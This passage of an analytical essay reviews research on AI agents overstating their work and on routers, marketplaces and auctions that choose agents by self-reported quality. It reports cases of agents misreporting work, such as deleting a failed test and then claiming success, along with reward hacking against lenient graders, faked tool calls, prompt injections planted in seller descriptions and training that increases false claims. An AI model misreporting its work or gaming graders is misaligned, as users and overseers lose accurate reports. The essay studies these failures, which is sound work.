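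The 80.4% in OverclaimBench is far higher than the rates in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, an organization that investigates AI behaviour. The sessions came from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. A language model checked them for overselling, meaning overconfident, misleading or false statements about success, and marked the severe cases. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

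| Study | What counts | Reports or sessions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading about files read | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading about files read | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
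| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

Part of the difference arises because the OverclaimBench rate excludes runs in which the agent finished its review and so had no unfinished work to hide. Including those runs lowers the rate to 54.6%. The jobs were also unusually demanding. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and scattered the evidence because simpler jobs did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work.

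The threshold for counting a case matters even more. Zhang counted a case as severe only if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. A false claim to have read 240 proofs might not qualify if it had no consequences. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that the record contradicted or did not support, including minor ones. They found at least one in 37.2% of reports from a collection where Zhang's figure was 1.8%. Many such claims accompany real work. In one session, an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong repository.

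The figures from Zhang's two samples differ by a factor of about eighteen. The users, tasks and models all varied between the samples, so the study can't show what caused the difference, and neither figure is a safe estimate for another company's agents. The SWE-chat studies use overlapping samples, so their agreement that agents misreport their work is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

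### Do incentives cause the false reports?

The OverclaimBench prompts offer no reward for claiming a full review, so any incentive to claim one would have to come from the agent's training. During training, a grader that reads the report would set the reward, so overstating the work would raise the reward only if the grader accepted the claim.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that graders often cannot tell whether the agent did the work, so they score a report that admits a gap lower than one that claims success. Training would then reinforce false claims, which would be a form of reward hacking. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough for agents to do everything they reported. Graders would then never have rewarded a false report, but training would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false reports would appear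 only on longer jobs.

Smyth and colleagues did not test the first explanation, but an experiment could do so in two steps. Researchers would first show a grader pairs of reports on the same unfinished work, one admitting the gap and one hiding it, and see which scored higher. They would then train two copies of a model, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also checks the transcript. If the first copy made more false claims on new tasks, even when both had done a similar amount of work, the report-only grader would be the likely cause.

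Some evidence suggests that language models are generous graders. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model the action logs and asked it whether the logs supported particular claims in the reports. Of 99 sampled claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%. The model was not grading for training, but its errors show that a grader with access to the log can still be too lenient.

Yang and colleagues cite a model that did learn to exploit its grader. It was trained to predict the output of software tools, and it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. Confident language evidently doesn't work on every grader, though. They also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive answer with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons before a GPT-4 judge.

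The closest thing to the second step comes from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), in which researchers deliberately trained a model against a weak grader. The model's score from that grader rose while its accuracy, as judged by a stronger one, fell. In one example from the paper, a user asked for sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The model misreported its own work by labelling its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" when the counts were wrong, apparently to convince the grader.

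According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI also blamed training for the false claims of its released o3 model, saying that graders had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible does not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one. Without results from the same model before and after the change, it is hard to say what the training achieved.

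Some false reports may have nothing to do with rewards. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof to check, in some runs the model approved it, restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked every line. The model may have recalled the familiar argument and mistaken it for the one in the file. The evidence shows that a weak grader can teach a model to make false claims, but not how much current agents overclaim for this reason.

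### Rewarding an honest confession

If graders reward false reports, developers could use graders that compare each claim with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and a list of common types of false claim. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught 60% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. But the method requires a trustworthy transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organization METR, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from a hacking incident.

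OpenAI's researchers instead tried rewarding the model for admitting what it did wrong. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

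Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 by faking a test result in its answer, or 0 by admitting failure there. If admitting the fake in a separate confession cancelled the reward, the model would lose 1 by being honest. Under OpenAI's method, it keeps the 1 and can earn more for an accurate confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. The confession's reward does not count toward the answer's reward, so the model also has no reason to give bad answers just to confess to them.

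OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations.

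In the weak-grader experiment, the researchers used an equally weak grader for the confessions. The answers got worse during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a grader. This matters because the method does not require anyone to know in advance whether the model broke a rule. The assumption could fail if a more capable model found such stories easy to invent.

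OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and a model that keeps its reward for cheating still has a reason to cheat. The protection covers only the training reward, so a model might still hide its failures to influence whether developers release it. Africa and Ting raise the same worry about self-grades.

According to OpenAI, most of the missed violations occurred because the model had misunderstood an instruction or had not noticed its mistake. An orchestrator is in a similar position when a subagent skips seven files without mentioning it. The orchestrator could confess that it never checked the subagent's work, but not that files were skipped, because it does not know that they were.

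## Routers that choose agents by what the agents say of themselves

A router has to choose an agent before the work starts, so it can't check the agent's claims against a transcript, as a user can with a coding agent's final report. It may know nothing about an agent except what the agent or its developer has published, such as a list of skills, a quality score or a few sentences of description.

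The agent card is a widely supported format for this information. It is part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents built by different companies give each other work. Google released A2A in April 2025, and a year later the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced support from more than 150 organizations. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, says clients can use the card to decide whether an agent suits a task. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online directory, lists 421 providers that publish cards, of which 258 conform to version 1.0 of the specification.

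A card is a small file at a fixed web address. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents the format, a card must contain a name, a description, a list of skills and the technical details a client needs to connect. Each skill has its own name, description and keywords, and can include example requests. The specification's sample card advertises a route planner with "advanced route planning" and a skill for finding driving routes that avoid traffic. The format has no field for a quality score, though developers can add fields through extensions.

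*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that a routing agent reads the skills that agents list when it decides where to send work. The guide compares the example requests to product copy. A2A doesn't define what any skill means. Two developers may call the same skill "legal review" and "contract analysis", so a router needs a language model or a hand-written table to match tasks to agents.

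### What a signed card proves

Version 1.0 of A2A, which its developers froze in March 2026, lets a provider sign its card. The provider computes a signature from the card's contents with a secret key, and a client uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the card since. Signing is optional, but the specification recommends that clients check a signature before they trust a card.

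Signatures help against an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. But as Ghumare points out, a client that has verified a signature must still decide whether to trust the organization that holds the key with the work.

A signature also doesn't show that the agent can do what the card advertises. A company can sign a card that describes a poor translator as excellent, and the signature will be valid. Clients can test some of the card's technical claims by using the agent. For example, if the card lists progress updates during a task, the client can see whether they arrive. Translation quality is much harder to check for a client that can't read the language.

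### Why the highest claim wins

A simulation published in March 2026 tested what happens when a router trusts the quality scores that agents give themselves. Three of the ten agents overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, and the other seven were honest. When the router always chose the agent with the highest claimed score, the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when it chose at random. The average rose to 0.95 when the router used attested scores, which come from someone other than the agent.

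Using the scores was worse than ignoring them because a router that picks the highest score gives all the work to one agent. Suppose the best honest agent has a quality of 0.95 and a weak agent has a quality of 0.55. If the weak agent overstates its quality by 0.45, it claims 1.00 and gets every task. A router that chose at random among ten agents would give it one task in ten.

Inflation has to be fairly large to cause this. Let *h* be the quality of the best agent, and assume that agent reports honestly. An inflator with true quality *t* that adds *d* to its score wins when

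*t* + *d* > *h*

The router then gets work of quality *t*, which is worse than a random choice if *t* is below the average quality of all the agents, *m*. Both conditions can hold only if

*d* > *h* − *m*

In the simulation, *h* was about 0.95 and *m* about 0.68, so an inflator had to add more than 0.27, and all three did. If the inflators had exaggerated less or been fairly good at the work, choosing agents by claimed score could have beaten choosing at random.

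In 36 variations of the simulation, routing by claimed scores did worse than choosing agents at random in only 10, yet the paper describes the effect as reliable when dishonest agents are present. Claimed scores may still have been a poor guide in the other 26, since a router can beat random choice and still fall well short of choosing the best agent.

It also matters that only some agents inflated their scores. If all ten had added 0.40 and scores had no upper limit, the ranking would have stayed the same and the router would still have found the best agent. But on a scale that stops at 1, every agent with a true quality of 0.60 or more would report a score of 1, and the router could not tell them apart.

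The author assigned the inflation, so the simulation shows how false scores affect a router, but not whether agents would learn to inflate their scores. The attested scores were the true values, so 0.95 is the result with perfect information. Real tests contain errors, and a router that picks the highest test result will tend to favour agents that got lucky on the test, for the same reason that it favours agents that honestly overestimate themselves.

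A follow-up with real Claude models used only ten tasks. Routing by claimed scores averaged 8.90, while random choice and routing by attested scores both averaged 9.30. Attested scores did no better than random choice, so this test offers no evidence that they help a router choose well. One or two poor answers could explain the 0.40 gap, which is a total of four points across the ten tasks.

### The evidence behind a score

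The same paper proposes labeling every quality score with the kind of evidence behind it. It distinguishes four kinds, each with its own drawbacks and gaps in what it can detect.

| Evidence | Source of the score | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-claimed | The agent or its developer | Almost none | Exaggeration and honest error |
| Observed at runtime | Results of the agent's earlier tasks | Grading finished work | New agents, and agents that rarely get work |
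| Attested by an issuer | An outside party that vouches for the agent | Testing the agent and vetting the issuer | A biased issuer, and changes since the test |
| Benchmarked externally | A shared test | Building the test and keeping it fresh | Tasks unlike the test, and agents tuned to pass it |

Scores observed at runtime have the advantage of coming from the work the principal wants done. But a router that stops using an agent after a few bad results may never get the later results that would show the agent was unlucky or has since improved. A reputation built over many tasks depends less on luck, but a new agent doesn't have one yet.

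A router that relies on an attested score has to trust the issuer instead of the agent. If developers pay for attestations and can choose among issuers, issuers have a reason to be generous. An attestation can also go out of date unnoticed, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or address. External benchmarks make agents easier to compare, but a high average on a legal benchmark may be a poor guide to how an agent will handle one unusual contract.

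An agent that inflates its score could also falsely label it "attested", so the labels need protection too. If the issuer of a score signs it together with the agent's name, version and test date, a router can confirm who issued the score and how old it is. The router must still judge whether the issuer tests carefully.

### How wording changes the choice

An agent card is mostly prose, so a router that uses a language model has to judge agents largely by how their developers describe them. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how strongly wording can affect a model's choice of tools, which are functions it can call to look something up or perform an action. A model chooses a tool much as a router chooses an agent, from a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs.

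Faghih and colleagues took requests from a public benchmark in which each request needs one particular tool. They gave the model two copies of that tool, which worked identically, and edited the description of one. When both descriptions were the same, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran each test twice, once in each order.

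For each of two models, the table shows how often it used the edited copy divided by how often it used the original. A value of 1 means the edit made no difference.

| Claim added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the best choice | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Its developers actively maintain it | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| An example of its use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A famous person or company is behind it | 1.1 to 1.4 | about 1 |
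| It has many users or admirers | 1.1 to 1.3 | about 1 |
| Several claims together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Bare assertion worked much better than claims that sound like evidence, such as endorsements and user numbers. Overall, ten models correctly used the copy with the assertive description in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. The most sensitive model was o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. It used the assertive copy in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may strengthen such preferences, but they would need more than one reasoning model to show this.

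These models were not necessarily choosing badly, because the two copies did the same thing, and GPT-4.1 completed about as many requests correctly as it did without the edits. Some of the claims would be good reasons to choose a tool if they were true, since a maintained tool is less likely to break. The experiment shows that wording can decide which of two equivalent tools a model picks. To learn how much quality a model would give up for a confident description, researchers would have to offer it a good tool with a plain description and a worse tool with a boastful one.

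The experiment shows why developers might feel they have to boast. When Faghih and colleagues gave one copy the assertive claim and the other the full combination of claims, the ten models on average used them almost equally, in 36.8% and 38.3% of cases. Boasting gains little when the competing copy also boasts, but a copy with a plain description is used much less than either. Each developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate regardless of what the others do, and once they all do, the descriptions no longer help the router.

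Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because nothing guarantees that a tool's description matches what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved, collected from other agents that used it.

### Agents that choose among sellers

Routers can often question agents as well as read their descriptions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents buy restaurant meals or contractors' services for their customers. They search for businesses, ask the businesses' agents about prices and amenities, receive offers and pay for one. A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement, and the customer's benefit is that value minus the price.

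Bansal and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation by adding false material to some businesses' descriptions. They used invented awards and customer reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and prompt injections, which are passages disguised as instructions to the assistant. They then counted the payments those businesses received.

The tactics' effect depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.

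GPT-4.1 thus resisted false advertising in the marketplace but was easily swayed in the tool experiment. One possible reason is that it could ask sellers about prices and amenities, while the tools differed only in their descriptions. Another is that the sellers used fake awards and reviews, which resemble the endorsements and user numbers that had only a modest effect on GPT-4.1's choice of tools. Neither study can separate these explanations, but the first explanation suggests an easy precaution: have the router ask each agent specific questions whose answers it can check.

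Good information helps only if the router compares its options, and the assistants often didn't. They chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least prone to this, but even it took the first offer from a contractor in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. The order of the search results made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's choices, so it was favoring early replies rather than a position on the list. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants settled for the first acceptable offer. A router that did this would reward agents for answering quickly, and accurate quality scores would do little to correct it.

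When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. A router searching a large directory of agents may therefore do better with a short list that another method has already filtered.

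The tool and marketplace experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Susceptibility varied so much among models of the same period that these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would choose. Companies that run routers can repeat the tests on their own models fairly cheaply, since the tests require only pairs of agents with known quality and different descriptions.

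### Training a model to win its audience

In both studies, the researchers wrote the exaggerated claims themselves, so the results show that such claims sway some choosers, but not that agents learn to make them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model trained on an audience's choices starts making false claims on its own.

El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers had chosen. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict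 the readers' comments on both versions.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the readers' choices alone decided which messages the models trained on. El and Zou then tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles. Readers compared the messages with the untrained model's, and GPT-4o checked each message against its source. The table gives the results for text feedback. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product in the sales task, or as disinformation in the other two tasks.

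| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the trained model won more often and made more false or misleading claims. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts increased in both models.

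The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more uniform than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain with the other model's harm. The gains are also measured in percentage points of win rate, while the increases in harm are relative to low starting rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, for example, is an increase in the flagged share of Qwen's posts from 1.7% to 4.8%.

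Llama's social media posts are an important exception. They became more popular with readers while the share containing disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so winning an audience evidently doesn't always require false claims. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the theory that false claims spread because they persuade readers. If that were so, the rise of about 40% in misrepresentation would probably have won more sales, but the win rate barely moved.

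Fine-tuning itself might have caused some of the harm by making the models less likely to follow the instruction to be truthful. El and Zou can't rule this out because they compared the trained models with untrained ones. A better control would be a model trained on messages picked at random from each pair. If it made as many false claims as the models trained on winning messages, the readers' preferences would not be the cause.

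The improvement in persuasion also held with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to its win rate with simulated readers. The human study measured only which text people preferred, so it does not show that they preferred the false claims.

The models wrote these messages to promote products, candidates and news stories, not to describe themselves. Still, a router's choices could shape agents' self-descriptions in the same way. A developer might try several versions of an agent card and keep the one that attracts the most tasks. If exaggerated versions attract more tasks, the developer will end up with an exaggerated card without having decided to deceive anyone.

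Removing messages with false claims before the audience chooses would weaken this pressure, because a model would never train on a lie that won. This seems feasible for sales pitches, because a checker can compare each pitch with the product description. An agent card has no such reference text, so someone who wants to check a claim that an agent is good at reviewing contracts has to give it contracts to review.

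## Coding models that bid for work

A developer who writes a boastful agent card wants to win tasks, but a model can overstate its chances of success even without an incentive. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) studied this with language models that repair software. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task, without mentioning an auction, and then calculated what the model would have bid for the job.

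### Why hold an auction at all

A central router has to predict how well each agent will do on each task. An auction leaves that prediction to the agents, which helps if an agent has information about its fit to the task that the principal lacks. Fradkin and Krishnan argue this using two agents, one cheap and one stronger but more expensive.

Suppose a solved task is worth $10 to the principal, and an attempt costs $1 with the cheap agent and $3 with the strong one. Either agent could solve 50% of the tasks, only the strong one could solve another 30%, only the cheap one 10%, and neither the remaining 10%.

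| Rule | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the cheap agent | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Always use the strong agent | 80% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Run both at once | 90% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Try the cheap agent, then the strong one if it fails | 90% | $2.20 | $6.80 |
| Auction between agents that know what they can solve | 90% | $1.50 | $7.50 |

The auction gives each task to the cheapest agent that can solve it, and no agent bids when none can. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that such an auction does at least as well as using either agent alone or running both. They do not compare it with trying the cheaper agent first and using the other only if the first fails. In this example, that rule achieves most of the gain without requiring agents to predict whether they will succeed, but it needs a reliable test of success and time for a second attempt.

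The proof assumes that agents know exactly which tasks they can solve. Fradkin and Krishnan say a weaker signal would be enough if it gave the principal new information. They argue that agents can have such information, even though there are few leading models and anyone can test them, because an agent also includes its tools, its instructions and whatever its operator has given it, much of which an outside principal can't see. MarketBench leaves most of this out. The models saw a task's description and the commands for testing a fix, which the principal also had, so the benchmark tests only whether a model can predict its own performance from a description.

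### Forecasts made before the attempt

The 93 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a fix works. Before attempting a task, each of six models estimated its chance of solving the task in one attempt and how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with runs in which the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work.

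The models were about equally good at the tasks, with pass rates between 75% and 81%, but their average stated chances of passing ranged from 61% to 93%. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview overstated its chances on average, by 12 percentage points. The other five understated theirs, the three GPT models by 13 to 17 points.

Some of that caution may come from the prompt, which asked about "one attempt". Nothing in Fradkin and Krishnan's account of the prompt suggests that it described the tools the models would have. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 with the command line and test feedback, but only 24 when it had to submit each fix without running anything, even with a second try.

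The models also underestimated how many tokens they would need, but the published figures differ on by how much. *MarketBench* gives the median ratio of estimated to actual tokens as 0.02 in its main text and 0.19 in its appendix. A blog post about the work, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, gives 0.2 as the overall ratio and 0.02 as Gemini's, but later uses 0.02 for the models as a group. A ratio of about 0.2 fits the results for individual models better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, forecast 14,774 tokens and used 35,820.

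### How a forecast becomes a bid

Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid from the model's forecasts. Let *p* be the stated chance of success, *c* the expected token cost and *b* the payment for success, and suppose a failure costs the bidder $2. The bidder breaks even when

*pb* − 2(1 − *p*) − *c* = 0

so the lowest payment it can accept is

*b* = (*c* + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most the principal would pay. A program drew the reserve at random between $0 and $1, and the model won if its bid was below the reserve. With a uniform draw, a bid of $0.15 wins 85% of the time and a bid above $1 never wins.

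The table excludes token costs and shows what each model would bid if it stated its average forecast on every task. The last column gives the win rates from the full simulation.

| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Bid at the average forecast | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | $0.15 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | $0.61 | 28.2% |
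| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | $0.64 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | $1.02 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | $1.16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | $1.26 | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won almost sixteen times as many auctions. A model that always reported the true success rate of 0.806 would bid $0.48 and win about half the auctions. Understating its success rate therefore means GPT-5.2 also hurts the principal, which turns away an agent that could have done the work.

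GPT-5.2 won a few auctions because its forecasts varied. A bid falls below $1 only if the stated chance is above two thirds, and some of its forecasts must have been above that level. GPT-5-mini had a lower average forecast but won four times as often, so it must have stated high chances more often. The Claude models won less than you would expect from their average forecasts, partly because they expected to use the most tokens. Another reason is that the bid rises faster as *p* falls, so a forecast far below the average raises the average bid more than a forecast equally far above it lowers the bid.

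The profits that Fradkin and Krishnan report are harder to reconcile with their stated rules. If Gemini had bid $0.15 on every task, passed 80.6% of the tasks it won and lost $2 on each failure, it would have earned about 6 cents per task, but the reported figure is 30 cents. The win rates agree with the rules, so they are better evidence.

### Why being right on average is not enough

Suppose two agents can each solve exactly the half of a set of tasks that the other can't. If both forecast a 0.5 chance of success on every task, they are perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give the router no basis for choosing between them, so it picks the right agent only half the time. If each instead forecasts 0.7 on the tasks it can solve and 0.6 on those it can't, both are overconfident, with an average forecast of 0.65, but a router that picks the agent with the higher forecast picks the right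 one every time.

The reports help the router in this example because they distinguish tasks likely to succeed from tasks likely to fail. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change it.

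When agents compete, their forecasts must be comparable across agents as well as rank each agent's own tasks correctly. If one agent's forecasts run from 0.8 to 0.9 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6, the router always picks the first. The router can fix this by rescaling each agent's forecasts based on its record, but rescaling doesn't help with an agent that states 0.5 for every task.

The MarketBench scores suggest that most of the models were poor at predicting which tasks they would pass. Forecasting Gemini's pass rate of 0.806 on every task would give an average Brier score of 0.806 × 0.194, or 0.156, where lower is better. Gemini's own score was about 0.174. Its average overstatement of 0.123 accounts for 0.015 of the difference (0.123²), so lowering every forecast by 0.123 would only have brought it roughly level with the constant forecast. The same holds for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-pro. Only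 the two Claude models beat a constant forecast, by 6% and 2%. GPT-5-mini did worst, 30% behind, so the high forecasts that won it auctions were not a good sign of success.

Auction designers can correct an agent's confidence before it becomes a bid. *Agora* (2026), a system that auctions parts of a task to agents, starts with calibrated confidence and raises it to a power of at most 1, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 matters less than the difference between 0.50 and 0.60. It then subtracts a penalty for price and delay. The exponent makes the router more likely to choose a cheaper agent, but it doesn't change the order of two agents that cost the same.

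### When the highest honest estimate wins

Picking the highest of several honest estimates disappoints the principal by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose each of three agents has a 0.6 chance of success and sincerely puts it at either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability and independently of the others. At least one of them says 0.7 in seven cases out of eight, so the highest estimate averages

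(7/8) × 0.7 + (1/8) × 0.5 = 0.675

The principal expects 67.5% of the tasks to succeed and gets 60%. With ten agents, it expects almost 70% and still gets 60%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this disappointment arises in general when someone takes unbiased but uncertain estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one. It grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject, gives figures for options of equal value whose estimates have bell-shaped errors. The average overestimate is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with thirty.

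In auctions, the effect is called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win it and overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites two examples from a review. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

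The three agents so far are equally good, so the principal is disappointed but hasn't chosen badly. It does choose badly if the weaker agents' estimates are noisier. For example, suppose one agent has a 0.7 chance of success and always reports 0.7, while nine others have a 0.6 chance and each independently report 0.45 or 0.75 with equal probability. At least one of the nine will report 0.75 in 511 cases out of 512, so the best agent almost never gets the work.

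Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the principal already knows, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a typical value. A router that has learned that the nine agents' estimates vary randomly around 0.6 would treat a 0.75 from one of them as 0.6 and pick the best agent. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the router expects the same of every agent, the adjustment lowers the router's expectations without changing its choice.

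Gemini had no rival bidders in the simulated auctions and its error was a steady bias, so its success was not a winner's curse of this kind. However, *Decision System Engineering* points out that when bidders have different biases, competition also selects the winner for its bias. An agent that is sincerely overconfident about everything therefore keeps winning against equally capable rivals until the router corrects for its record.

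### A live market

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for 50 of the tasks. Each model stated a price and a chance of success, and the operator gave the task to the one with the highest score:

*p* × (value − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost

If the winner failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The penalty for failure was proportional to 0.5 + *p*, where *p* was the model's stated chance of success, so that an overconfident model would lose more when it failed. But the rule for choosing a winner still favoured confident bids, because the score multiplied the penalty by 1 − *p*, and above *p* = 0.25 the product falls as *p* rises. A model that stated 0.6 had 0.44 units deducted for the risk of failure, while one that stated 0.9 had only 0.14 deducted.

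The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions. A rerun of the same market solved 23. A central router solved 27. In that setup, GPT-5.2-pro read about the tasks and the available models, then assigned the work. A market in which each model saw a record of its past performance before bidding solved 28.

These results are too close to rank the methods. They all lie between 23 and 29, and two runs of the unchanged market spanned the same range. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge this. They blame the poor rerun mainly on Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed weakly. This fits the forecasts, but one rerun isn't enough to tell how often it would happen. They also suggest that the market beat GPT-5.2 mostly because it had several models to draw on, since the central router had the same advantage and did about as well. That is plausible,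 but the market's lead was small enough to be chance.

### Showing a model its own record

The record was in a short text that Fradkin and Krishnan call a self-knowledge card. For each task, the card listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks, the average chance of passing it had forecast for them, and how far it had underestimated its token use. Where there was enough data, the card also gave the model's results on other bugs from the same project. Before one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had passed 81.5% of the other tasks after forecasting 76.6%. On those from the same project, it had passed 85.7% after forecasting 68.0%.

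When the models repeated their forecasts for all 93 tasks with the card, their average stated chance of passing rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, against a pass rate of 79.0%. The typical gap between stated chances and results fell from 0.107 to 0.062. In the simulated auctions, wins shifted from Gemini to the OpenAI models. But the forecasts still scored 2% worse overall than a constant forecast, so the card mostly corrected the models' averages.

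This is unsurprising, because a principal that can write the card already knows everything on it. The principal could correct the forecasts itself, or ignore them and use the pass rates. Self-reports are useful in an auction only if they add information about the task at hand, which a summary of past results can't directly supply.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts in turn. Success earned the model $1 and failure cost it $1, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half. The model saw the outcome of every contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned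 almost nothing.

### Harder tasks and newer models

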